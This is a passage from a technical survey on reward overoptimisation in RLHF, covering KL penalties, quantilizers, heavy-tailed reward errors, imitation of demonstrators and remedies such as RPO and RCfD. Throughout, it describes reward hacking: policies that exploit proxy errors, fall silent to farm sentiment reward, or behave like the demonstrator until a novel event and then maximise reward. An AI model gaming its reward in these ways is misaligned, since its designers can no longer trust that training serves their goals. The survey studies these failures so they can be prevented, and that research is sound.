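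The condition on underrating is essential, because Carey proves that if the proxy may be wrong by any amount in either direction, every strategy except pure imitation can do arbitrarily badly. Demonstrations determine only the average error, and a huge error in one direction can offset a huge error in the other. The cap still limits the expected amount of any given harm, but designers must know that the harm is small under the reference policy. With a cap of ten times, for example, a one-in-a-thousand risk rises to at most one in a hundred, which may be acceptable, but the cap gives no useful guarantee against a failure that is already frequent.

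Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with separate proxy and true rewards. In a driving task, the proxy was distance to the right, and the agent lost a point of true reward for every step before the finish. In a hopping task, the proxy was how far a robot leaned forward. In a pinball game, it was a score that the player could inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning obtained high proxy rewards but low true rewards on all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it on each. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Only the pinball game met the condition of the theorem. One reason the results do not match the theorem is that it applies to the ideal quantilizer, which the trained networks only approximate.

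The cap weakens quickly if a quantilizer acts repeatedly. With q = 0.1 at each of ten decisions, an episode could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Carey avoids the problem by ranking whole episodes. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the idea to choosing a policy when the reward omits an unknown penalty.

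### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

These bounds describe the worst case. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happened in practice. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing.

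The policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimised them against each proxy by reinforcement learning or best-of-n and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

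On both curves, the gain eventually falls back to zero. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Beyond that point, if the curves still hold, the policy is worse than the one it started from.

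Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

Gao and colleagues also asked what kind of error could cause the decline. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise, selecting for a high proxy reward still raises the gold score on average. When the gold score and the noise have equal variances, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy reward. Because such noise slows improvement but never reverses it, they attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better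 and continue to reward length when it no longer helps.

Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty in only one set of their reinforcement learning runs. In that set, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference policy. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training early would have done. It also let the policy collect more proxy reward at a given distance, but did not raise the gold score there. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. It fits the floor R·√(K/2), which depends on the final distance and not on whether a penalty or an early stop produced it.

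Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, but its gold score peaked higher, the reverse of the ranking in the three-response example. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. A policy can move far from the reference without changing either reward, and a very small but well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

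Developers might be able to move the peak by retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons as optimisation proceeds. If they do this k times, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b·d·ln k, assuming that a and b stay the same from one round to the next. The study did not test that assumption, and it cannot show what happens when the gold model differs from what people want.

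### Later measurements

*RePO* (2025) extends the curves to a method that trains directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It fits a curve of the same form, but replaces the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4, and KL divergence with the average reward margin during training. The curve fits well, which suggests that overoptimisation does not require an explicit reward model. The result does not confirm any particular KL budget, because the curve is not plotted against KL divergence. GPT-4's verdicts are also a proxy for human judgement.

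Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. The developers have M comparisons, and a prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. No policy within K nats of the reference policy can then gain more than

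σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is Mroueh's limit. The part with M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the rest, so the policy can at best choose the response with the highest reward among those 2pM, and the expected maximum of m normal variables grows only as √(2·ln m).

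More data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%, and raises the KL budget beyond which more distance stops helping from about 7 nats to 13. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a reference model and found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. Across ten proxies of the smallest size, trained on different amounts of data, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results for that size are stronger evidence of slow growth than of the square root specifically. For the two larger sizes, the square root fitted significantly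 better. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference, and when they reweighted the sampled responses by exp(r̂/β) instead of choosing the best one.

The theory explains why the true reward stops improving, but not why it then falls. Aouad and colleagues build their matching example with a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy never lowers the true reward on average. A decline requires a proxy that is confidently wrong about unfamiliar responses. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies, so their evidence covers only selecting among the reference model's own responses.

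A recent training run looks much worse than the 2022 curves. *Better Call Reward* (2026) examines a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The table covers three early checkpoints of a 476-step run, with accuracy measured on 84 held-out questions.

| Step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
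| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

Training lowered accuracy on a set of 320 questions by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. If the true reward ever rose in this run, it had started to fall by step 30.

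The logged distances look too small for such a drop. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, so a policy 0.0073 nats from the reference policy can be at most 6 percentage points less accurate. If we also allow for the first checkpoint's distance from the reference policy, accuracy could have fallen by at most 8 points between steps 15 and 45, but it fell by 17. Chance may account for part of the excess, since there were only 84 questions. The logged values also come from training batches, not from the held-out questions. Another likely reason is that GRPO software commonly reports KL divergence per token. At 0.0073 nats per token, a 300-token response is about 2.2 nats from the reference policy, and at that distance the bound no longer rules out any fall in accuracy.

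## Where the KL penalty fails

As of 2026, most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The penalty can fail for three reasons. First, if a few responses have enormous proxy rewards, a policy can raise its average proxy reward while barely increasing its KL divergence from the reference policy. Second, the reference policy only imitates the expert, so a policy close to it may do things the expert never would. Third, a cloned reference may be so overconfident in unfamiliar states that the penalty stops the learner from improving, even when the reward is correct.

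### Rare responses with enormous scores

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the reference policy produces extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Financial returns are an example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

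Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M, and any ε above zero, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original of less than ε.

The proof works by raising the probability of exceeding a large threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired gain, and scaling down the probability of everything below t to compensate. Values above t are worth at least t, so the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed distribution and any positive a, ln(1/p) is smaller than a·t once t is large enough, which makes the divergence smaller than c·a. The divergence therefore shrinks to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at about c or more.

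Suppose the proxy reward of a response from the base policy exceeds t with probability t⁻², for t of at least 1. The mean reward is then 2, and one response in 100 million scores above 10,000. Those responses score 20,000 on average, so a policy that raises their probability to 0.001 gains about 20 in average reward. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.01 nats. A policy that instead raises the probability of scoring above one million to 1 in 100,000 also gains about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t), a gain of 20 would require a KL divergence of at least about 17 nats.

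Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. A response's reward depends only on the finished text, and adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. A policy can therefore produce any distribution over complete responses by giving each token the right conditional probability. The proof multiplies the probabilities of all responses with reward above the threshold by the same factor, so the policy's divergence from the reference is no larger than the divergence between the two reward distributions.

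Theorem 2 covers light-tailed rewards, where limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean reward, and the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. If the true reward is light-tailed but the proxy is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true reward is practically the same as the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

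The theorem proves less damage than the name suggests. These policies are almost identical to the reference policy, so if the true reward is bounded, the lower bound based on total variation distance still holds. Training just fails to improve on the reference policy. A policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference can cause serious harm only if the harm itself is heavy-tailed. For example, if harms exceed t with probability t⁻², the calculation above shows that a policy 0.01 nats from the reference can cause 20 more units of harm on average.

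The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such a policy. With a fixed penalty β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence will both keep growing, in which case true reward could also improve. They are more worried about systems that hold the KL divergence at a target. In their toy model, the policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error and how extreme that error is. More extreme exploits raise the proxy reward but also increase the KL divergence. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy can offset that increase with the least loss of proxy reward by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall.

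The theorem does not apply to bounded proxy rewards. If the developers cap the reward in the example at 10, a policy 0.01 nats away gains less than 0.7. A cap of 10,000 helps much less, since the policy with a 0.001 chance of reaching it still gains about 10. Capping may also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. A bound also does not prevent reward hacking, which occurred in the three-response example even though the exploit's proxy reward was only 3.

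### Light tails and dependent errors

Theorem 4 describes a favourable case. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

This result follows from the form of the best policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r̂/β). Since the proxy reward r̂ is the sum of the true reward and an error, this factor is the product of one term for each. If the true reward and the error are independent, the error's term doesn't change the distribution of the true reward. For a given β, the policy therefore earns as much true reward as it would with a perfect proxy, although it moves further from the reference.

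Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast when a system picks at random among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the expected true reward returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. This is because when the sum of a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed quantity is very large, the heavy-tailed one usually accounts for most of it. Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers can lose the benefit of optimisation in the same way, even though they cap probability ratios.

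Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker assumptions that seem sufficient may not be. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it is not independent of the true reward. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The responses with the highest proxy rewards are mediocre, because only mediocre responses have errors. As the proxy-reward threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses above it therefore stops growing. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest errors to pass the threshold.

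El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the error matters. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, selecting for proxy values above a high threshold m gives an expected goal of about

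m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a exceeds b. The factor is then positive for every possible c, so the goal keeps rising.

Without that assumption, the factor in the same formula can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so the goal falls by 0.25 units for every unit the proxy reward rises. Light tails therefore don't rule out reward hacking when the error varies more than the goal and tends to be high where the goal is low. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

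Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case where a heavier tail does less damage. The goal has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and the error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. When the proxy exceeds 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 with the heavier tail and 0.001 with the lighter one.

### Looking for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a real reference policy would produce. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a slight skew towards high values.

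Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored about 2.2, but its probability under Llama was around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, which requires a large gain in reward at a small KL divergence.

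The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out extreme scores elsewhere. The tests also measured the proxy reward, not its error. A light-tailed proxy makes a light-tailed error likely, but in unusual cases the true reward and the error can both have heavy tails that cancel in the proxy.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising proxy scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and restoring the original sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores with GRPO. A larger reward model not used in training supplied the gold scores.

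With a KL penalty, the relation between reward and divergence became unstable, and the gold score no longer rose steadily with the proxy reward. The same happened when Zhang and colleagues added heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead. A Rényi divergence penalty, which weights large probability ratios more heavily, kept the gold score and proxy reward in closer agreement.

Raising the scores to a power preserves their order, so best-of-n sampling would choose the same responses as before. In that experiment, the failure came from the size of the scores, not from a worse ranking. Developers can therefore cause the same failure just by rescaling a reward.

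### Close to the imitation, far from the expert

The second failure occurs even with bounded rewards. Supervised training on demonstrations keeps KL(expert‖reference) small, because the training loss averages over the expert's actions, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖reference) small. Designers who trust the expert would want to limit KL(policy‖expert), but *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that one can't calculate this without access to the expert's policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that this third divergence can be infinite even when the first two are small.

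Suppose the expert never swerves, and the reference policy swerves 1% of the time at one decision. The divergence KL(expert‖reference) is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the reference has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the expert. With a budget of 1 nat of divergence from the reference at that decision, a trained policy could swerve about 36% of the time.

The lower bound on average true reward still carries over from the reference to the expert, provided the imitation is accurate in the situations that arise. The protection against rare disasters does not carry over, because the reference may give a small probability to an action that the expert would never take.

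### Events without precedent

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that observes a long sequence of human actions. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the demonstrator, giving more weight to those that predicted the actions well. The ideal version, Solomonoff induction, includes every computable hypothesis and gives a hypothesis whose program is n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

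The main theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, some policy earns nearly the highest achievable reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays within Δ bits for the rest of the agent's lifetime. Δ is the combined length of programs that compute the reward function, recognise E and specify the level of reward to aim for, plus a constant. The limit is 0.69·Δ in nats. The printed theorem gives a looser limit because it divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it.

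The proof pairs each hypothesis about the demonstrator with a modified copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-maximising actions. The change adds at most Δ bits to the program, so the copy's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Because E has never happened, both have predicted every past action equally well, and their relative weight has not changed. When E does happen, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-maximising actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the maximiser itself would give it, so the log-ratio is at most Δ bits. If Δ is 20 bits, the maximiser's KL divergence from the imitator after E is at most 14 nats, however many actions it takes.

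For example, suppose a driver gives demonstrations only on dry roads. The hypotheses "drive like this person" and "drive like this person until the first snow, then swerve and stay on the verge" both fit all of them. The second is slightly less plausible because it is slightly longer, but no amount of dry-road data can refute it.

More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can imitate the reference, which adds no KL divergence, until such an event occurs, and then use its whole KL budget. It can do this even if none of the humans whose actions trained the imitator would ever behave that way.

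### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The trained policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the reference policy. After each student reply, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the reply was.

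A constant penalty per token proved hard to tune. A small penalty no longer mattered once the policy found a rewarding strategy, and a larger one kept the policy from learning at all. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it earned much less reward than the others.

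The policies learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns allowed more replies in one conversation. The policies used much of their KL budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral predicted further silence, so staying silent added little to the KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

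| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and 10-nat policy | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and 20-nat policy | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat policies | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation to 512 tokens without raising the budget, the divergence per token halved, but the 10-nat policies were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat policies were silent more often. They conclude that developers should track the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

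These results are consistent with the bounds on average true reward, which allow a fall of any size once the divergence reaches 2 nats. The results show how little a policy may need to do to cause such a fall. The policy may also be further from the human data than from Mixtral, though this is less certain. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains such a silent teacher. However, they did not check the training data.

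### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a different reference policy, an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a human what to do.

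Suppose two hypotheses about the driver remain plausible when the first snow falls.

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.6 |

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. KL(policy‖imitator) is therefore at least as large as KL(policy‖demonstrator), so a policy that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the demonstrator. An action that the demonstrator would never take, such as swerving in the example, has zero probability under the imitator, so no finite budget allows it.

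The guarantee requires a large set of hypotheses. To keep the true demonstrator in the set with probability at least 1−δ, the threshold for including a hypothesis must be lower than δ times the demonstrator's initial weight. A demonstrator whose program has 1,000 bits has an initial weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Including such unlikely hypotheses leads to more disagreement and therefore more requests for help.

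A policy that never asks must use some of the KL budget on every disagreement. In the snow example, even the closest such policy uses 0.92 nats on one decision. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the trained policy to ask as well, so a human must be available. Under the earlier theorem, the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the probability of asking goes to zero, though perhaps slowly. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies the theorem but still produces about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

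Nobody can run this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. They also expect the method to limit how far a system can surpass humans.

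### From ideal predictors to trained networks

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and a neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues argue that the results may still apply because networks are trained on the same prediction objective and also seem biased toward simple explanations. They think that more careful predictors, which consider a wider range of hypotheses, will come closer to Solomonoff induction and therefore share its weakness.

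The Mixtral experiment supports part of this argument. The imitator gave some probability to silence, a simple behaviour that was probably very rare in its data, and reinforcement learning amplified it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that another part remains untested. Their theory predicts that the behaviour will be simple because a short program can describe reward maximisation, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

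If the required programs take up 100 bytes, Δ is 800 bits, or about 555 nats. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence needed for the failure, and this limit is far above the 10 and 20 nats in the experiment. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the failure at those two values, where the experiment is the only evidence for it.

A trained network can also make the KL penalty too strong, because it may be confident in one arbitrary action in an unfamiliar situation. An ideal Bayesian imitator would instead spread its probability over many actions, which makes the penalty too weak to stop an exploit.

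### Overconfident clones

This overconfidence causes the third failure, which blocks learning even when the reward is correct. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated robots with continuous actions. In each state, the policy draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean and variance come from a neural network. Behaviour cloning fits both to the demonstrations, but nothing in the training loss controls the variance in states away from them. In practice, the variance in those states often collapses towards zero, even though the clone should be least certain there.

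For two normal distributions, the KL divergence from the trained policy to the reference is

ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2,

where μ and σ are the policy's mean and standard deviation, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the reference policy's. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the means differ by 0.5. With σ₀ = 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 nats. With σ₀ = 0.01, it is about 1,300 nats, although the two policies recommend the same average actions as before.

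The gradient has the same problem. Rudner and colleagues prove that, for a given distance between the action and μ₀, the reference policy's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/σ₀². When σ₀ is small, the training updates mostly pull the policy towards the clone's mean, even in states where that mean is little better than a guess.

Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect of a reference policy's variance by testing values from 0.01 to 0.001 with the same mean, which achieved 60% of the best performance. Smaller variances led to larger penalties and gradients, unstable training and lower returns. Below 0.001, the gradients were too large for the computer to represent.

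Several standard remedies do not solve the problem. Regularising the clone during training did not prevent the collapse, and averaging several networks did not fully prevent it. A lower limit on the variance keeps the KL divergence finite, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards poor actions in states far from the demonstrations. All the cloned reference policies in the main experiments already had a limit of about 0.01.

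The remedy that worked was a Gaussian process, a non-parametric model that predicts actions by comparing the current state with the recorded examples. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and grows with distance from them, so the penalty is strict where the expert has shown what to do and loose elsewhere. In a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, Rudner and colleagues gave every reference policy the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time by itself. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained policy reached nearly 100%. With variances from neural networks, it reached at most 20% and later got worse.

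The reward in this task was success at opening the door, so it was correctly specified, but training still lowered it far below the reference policy's reward. When a policy scores below its reference, on either a proxy or the true reward, the cause can therefore be a faulty penalty rather than a faulty reward.

A Gaussian process takes more computing time as the data grow. On a simulated running task, one round of training took 16 seconds with 1,000 recorded steps and 47 seconds with 15,000, compared with 12 seconds for a neural network. However, 1,000 steps from a single demonstration worked as well as all 15,000.

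*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) addresses a related weakness in the policy that reinforcement learning starts from. It proves that ordinary cloning can fail to cover all the actions a demonstrator might take, so later training cannot discover some of them. The proposed alternative covers these actions, performs no worse than the ordinary clone before fine-tuning, and uses only supervised learning. It improved later reinforcement learning on simulated and real robots.

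Neither remedy protects against a wrong reward. In the road example, the demonstrations never show the verge, so a Gaussian process would have high variance there and barely penalise any action. This lets the learner discover how to return to the road if the reward is correct, but also lets it stay on the verge if the reward is the faulty proxy.

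## Letting demonstrations and expert takeovers supply what the reward omits

A KL penalty uses demonstrations only indirectly, through a reference policy that imitates them. Other methods keep the demonstrations in the training objective or have an expert ready to take over while the learner explores, so the reward doesn't have to express everything the designers want. How well this protects against a wrong reward depends on which behaviour the demonstrations cover and, with takeovers, on whether the expert is still present.

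### Training against the worst plausible reward

Many reward models fit a finite set of human comparisons about equally well, and they disagree most about responses unlike those in the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, therefore judge each policy by the reward model that is worst for it. Their algorithm chooses the policy π that maximises

min over r̂ of { η·[E_π(r̂) − E_base(r̂) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)] + loss(r̂) }.

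Here loss(r̂) measures how badly r̂ predicts the comparisons, and η sets the weight of the reward relative to that loss. The formula includes the reward of a baseline policy because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. If no comparison covers a response, some reward model can give it a low score without fitting the data any worse, so training does not push the policy towards it.

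If the set of reward models meets a regularity condition, such as convexity, the maximum and minimum in this objective can be swapped, which reduces it to a simple loss. For a given reward model, the best policy is π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z, whose penalised reward is β·ln Z. Solving for the reward gives r̂(y) = β·ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this into the baseline's reward cancels β·ln Z and leaves −β·E_base[ln π\*(y)] plus a constant, which is the ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's responses.

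The other part of the objective becomes the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO). They use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, so RPO is DPO plus imitation of those responses.

They illustrate the effect with three responses, A, B and C, and a single comparison in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever B has zero probability, no matter how the remaining probability is divided between A and C.

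| Policy | A (true reward 1) | B (0.5) | C (0) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| DPO, one possible solution | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The DPO policy in the table fits the comparison perfectly but does worse than the reference policy. The supervised loss removes this solution because it decreases as the probability of A increases.

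The theorem for the original objective concerns the true reward. Suppose that this reward belongs to the set of reward models, that all rewards lie between 0 and R, and that people's choices follow the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response grow exponentially with its lead in reward. With N comparisons and probability at least 1−δ, the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy π by at most

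[√6·(1+e^R)²·(C²+1)·ι + 4·KL(π‖π_ref)] / (4√N).

The factor ι grows slowly with the size of the set of reward models and with 1/δ. The coverage coefficient C compares the reward models' errors on π's responses with their errors on the dataset. C is large if π produces responses that the dataset lacks.

The data need to cover the comparison policy's responses well, but not the trained policy's. The true reward is one of the models, so the trained policy's true reward is at least its score under the worst model, apart from terms for the fit to the data. Training maximises this worst-case score, so the comparison policy's worst-case score can't be higher. The comparison policy's score differs from its true reward only through errors on its own responses, and the data limit those errors. Earlier bounds had to subtract the reward error on the trained policy's responses.

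However, the constants can make the bound useless. With C and ι both equal to 1 and 60,000 comparisons, the main term is 0.07 if R is 1 but 112 if R is 5, when no shortfall can exceed 5. The theorem also covers only errors from limited data. If the people who compare responses overlook a fault, the reward that explains their choices won't penalize it either, and more comparisons won't help.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models of about 7 billion parameters. DPO steadily lowered the probability of the preferred responses during training, and the supervised loss reduced this decline. On 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is conclusive by itself. RPO also scored higher on two chat benchmarks, including gains of 0.1 and 0.2 points out of 10 on MT-Bench.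 GPT-4 judged all of these tests, so they measure performance against another proxy.

### When demonstrations fit several rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Several rewards can make the same demonstrations look good, and a policy that maximises the wrong one may fail at the task. *PAGAR* (2023) proposes training against all rewards under which the demonstrations score well. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalises this as minimising the policy's largest regret over that set of rewards. Regret under a reward is the best return any policy could earn minus the trained policy's own return. A second policy, called the antagonist, estimates the best return.

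If the true reward is in the set and the trained policy's largest regret over the set is ρ, the policy's true return is at most ρ below the best possible return, and therefore at most ρ below the expert's. The method doesn't need to identify the true reward, but the smallest achievable ρ may be well above zero.

Suppose the set for the road-and-verge example contains the true reward and the proxy of 1.2. The expert earns 10 under both.

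| Policy | Regret, true reward | Regret, proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive | 0 | 2 |
| Swerve at once and stay | 10 | 0 |
| Drive 8⅓ times on average, then swerve and stay | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The last policy has the smallest worst-case regret, and its true return is 8.33. Under the criterion of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, which measures the worst shortfall from the expert, the best policy is to drive all the time, which earns 10. Minimising regret gives up some of the expert's return in case the verge is the better road. If it were, the minimum-regret policy would earn 10.33.

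*PAGAR* reports better results than earlier methods on complex imitation tasks with few demonstrations, but its guarantee requires a set of rewards that includes one suited to the task. Demonstrations can't rule out a harmful reward if they don't show the harm, as with the lava that never appeared in the designer's samples.

### Aiming for the demonstrations' score

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, keep a single proxy reward but stop maximising it. Their method, reward calibration from demonstration (RCfD), scores the model's response y and a demonstration y_d for the same prompt, and maximises

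−(r̂(y) − r̂(y_d))².

A response is therefore penalized equally for scoring above or below the demonstration. In the three-response example with a KL penalty, the ordinary, good and exploitative responses had proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. If the demonstration is a good response, their calibrated rewards are −1, 0 and −4, so the exploitative response scores worst. If the demonstration is ordinary, the policy learns to write ordinary responses, so the quality of the demonstrations also limits the quality of the policy.

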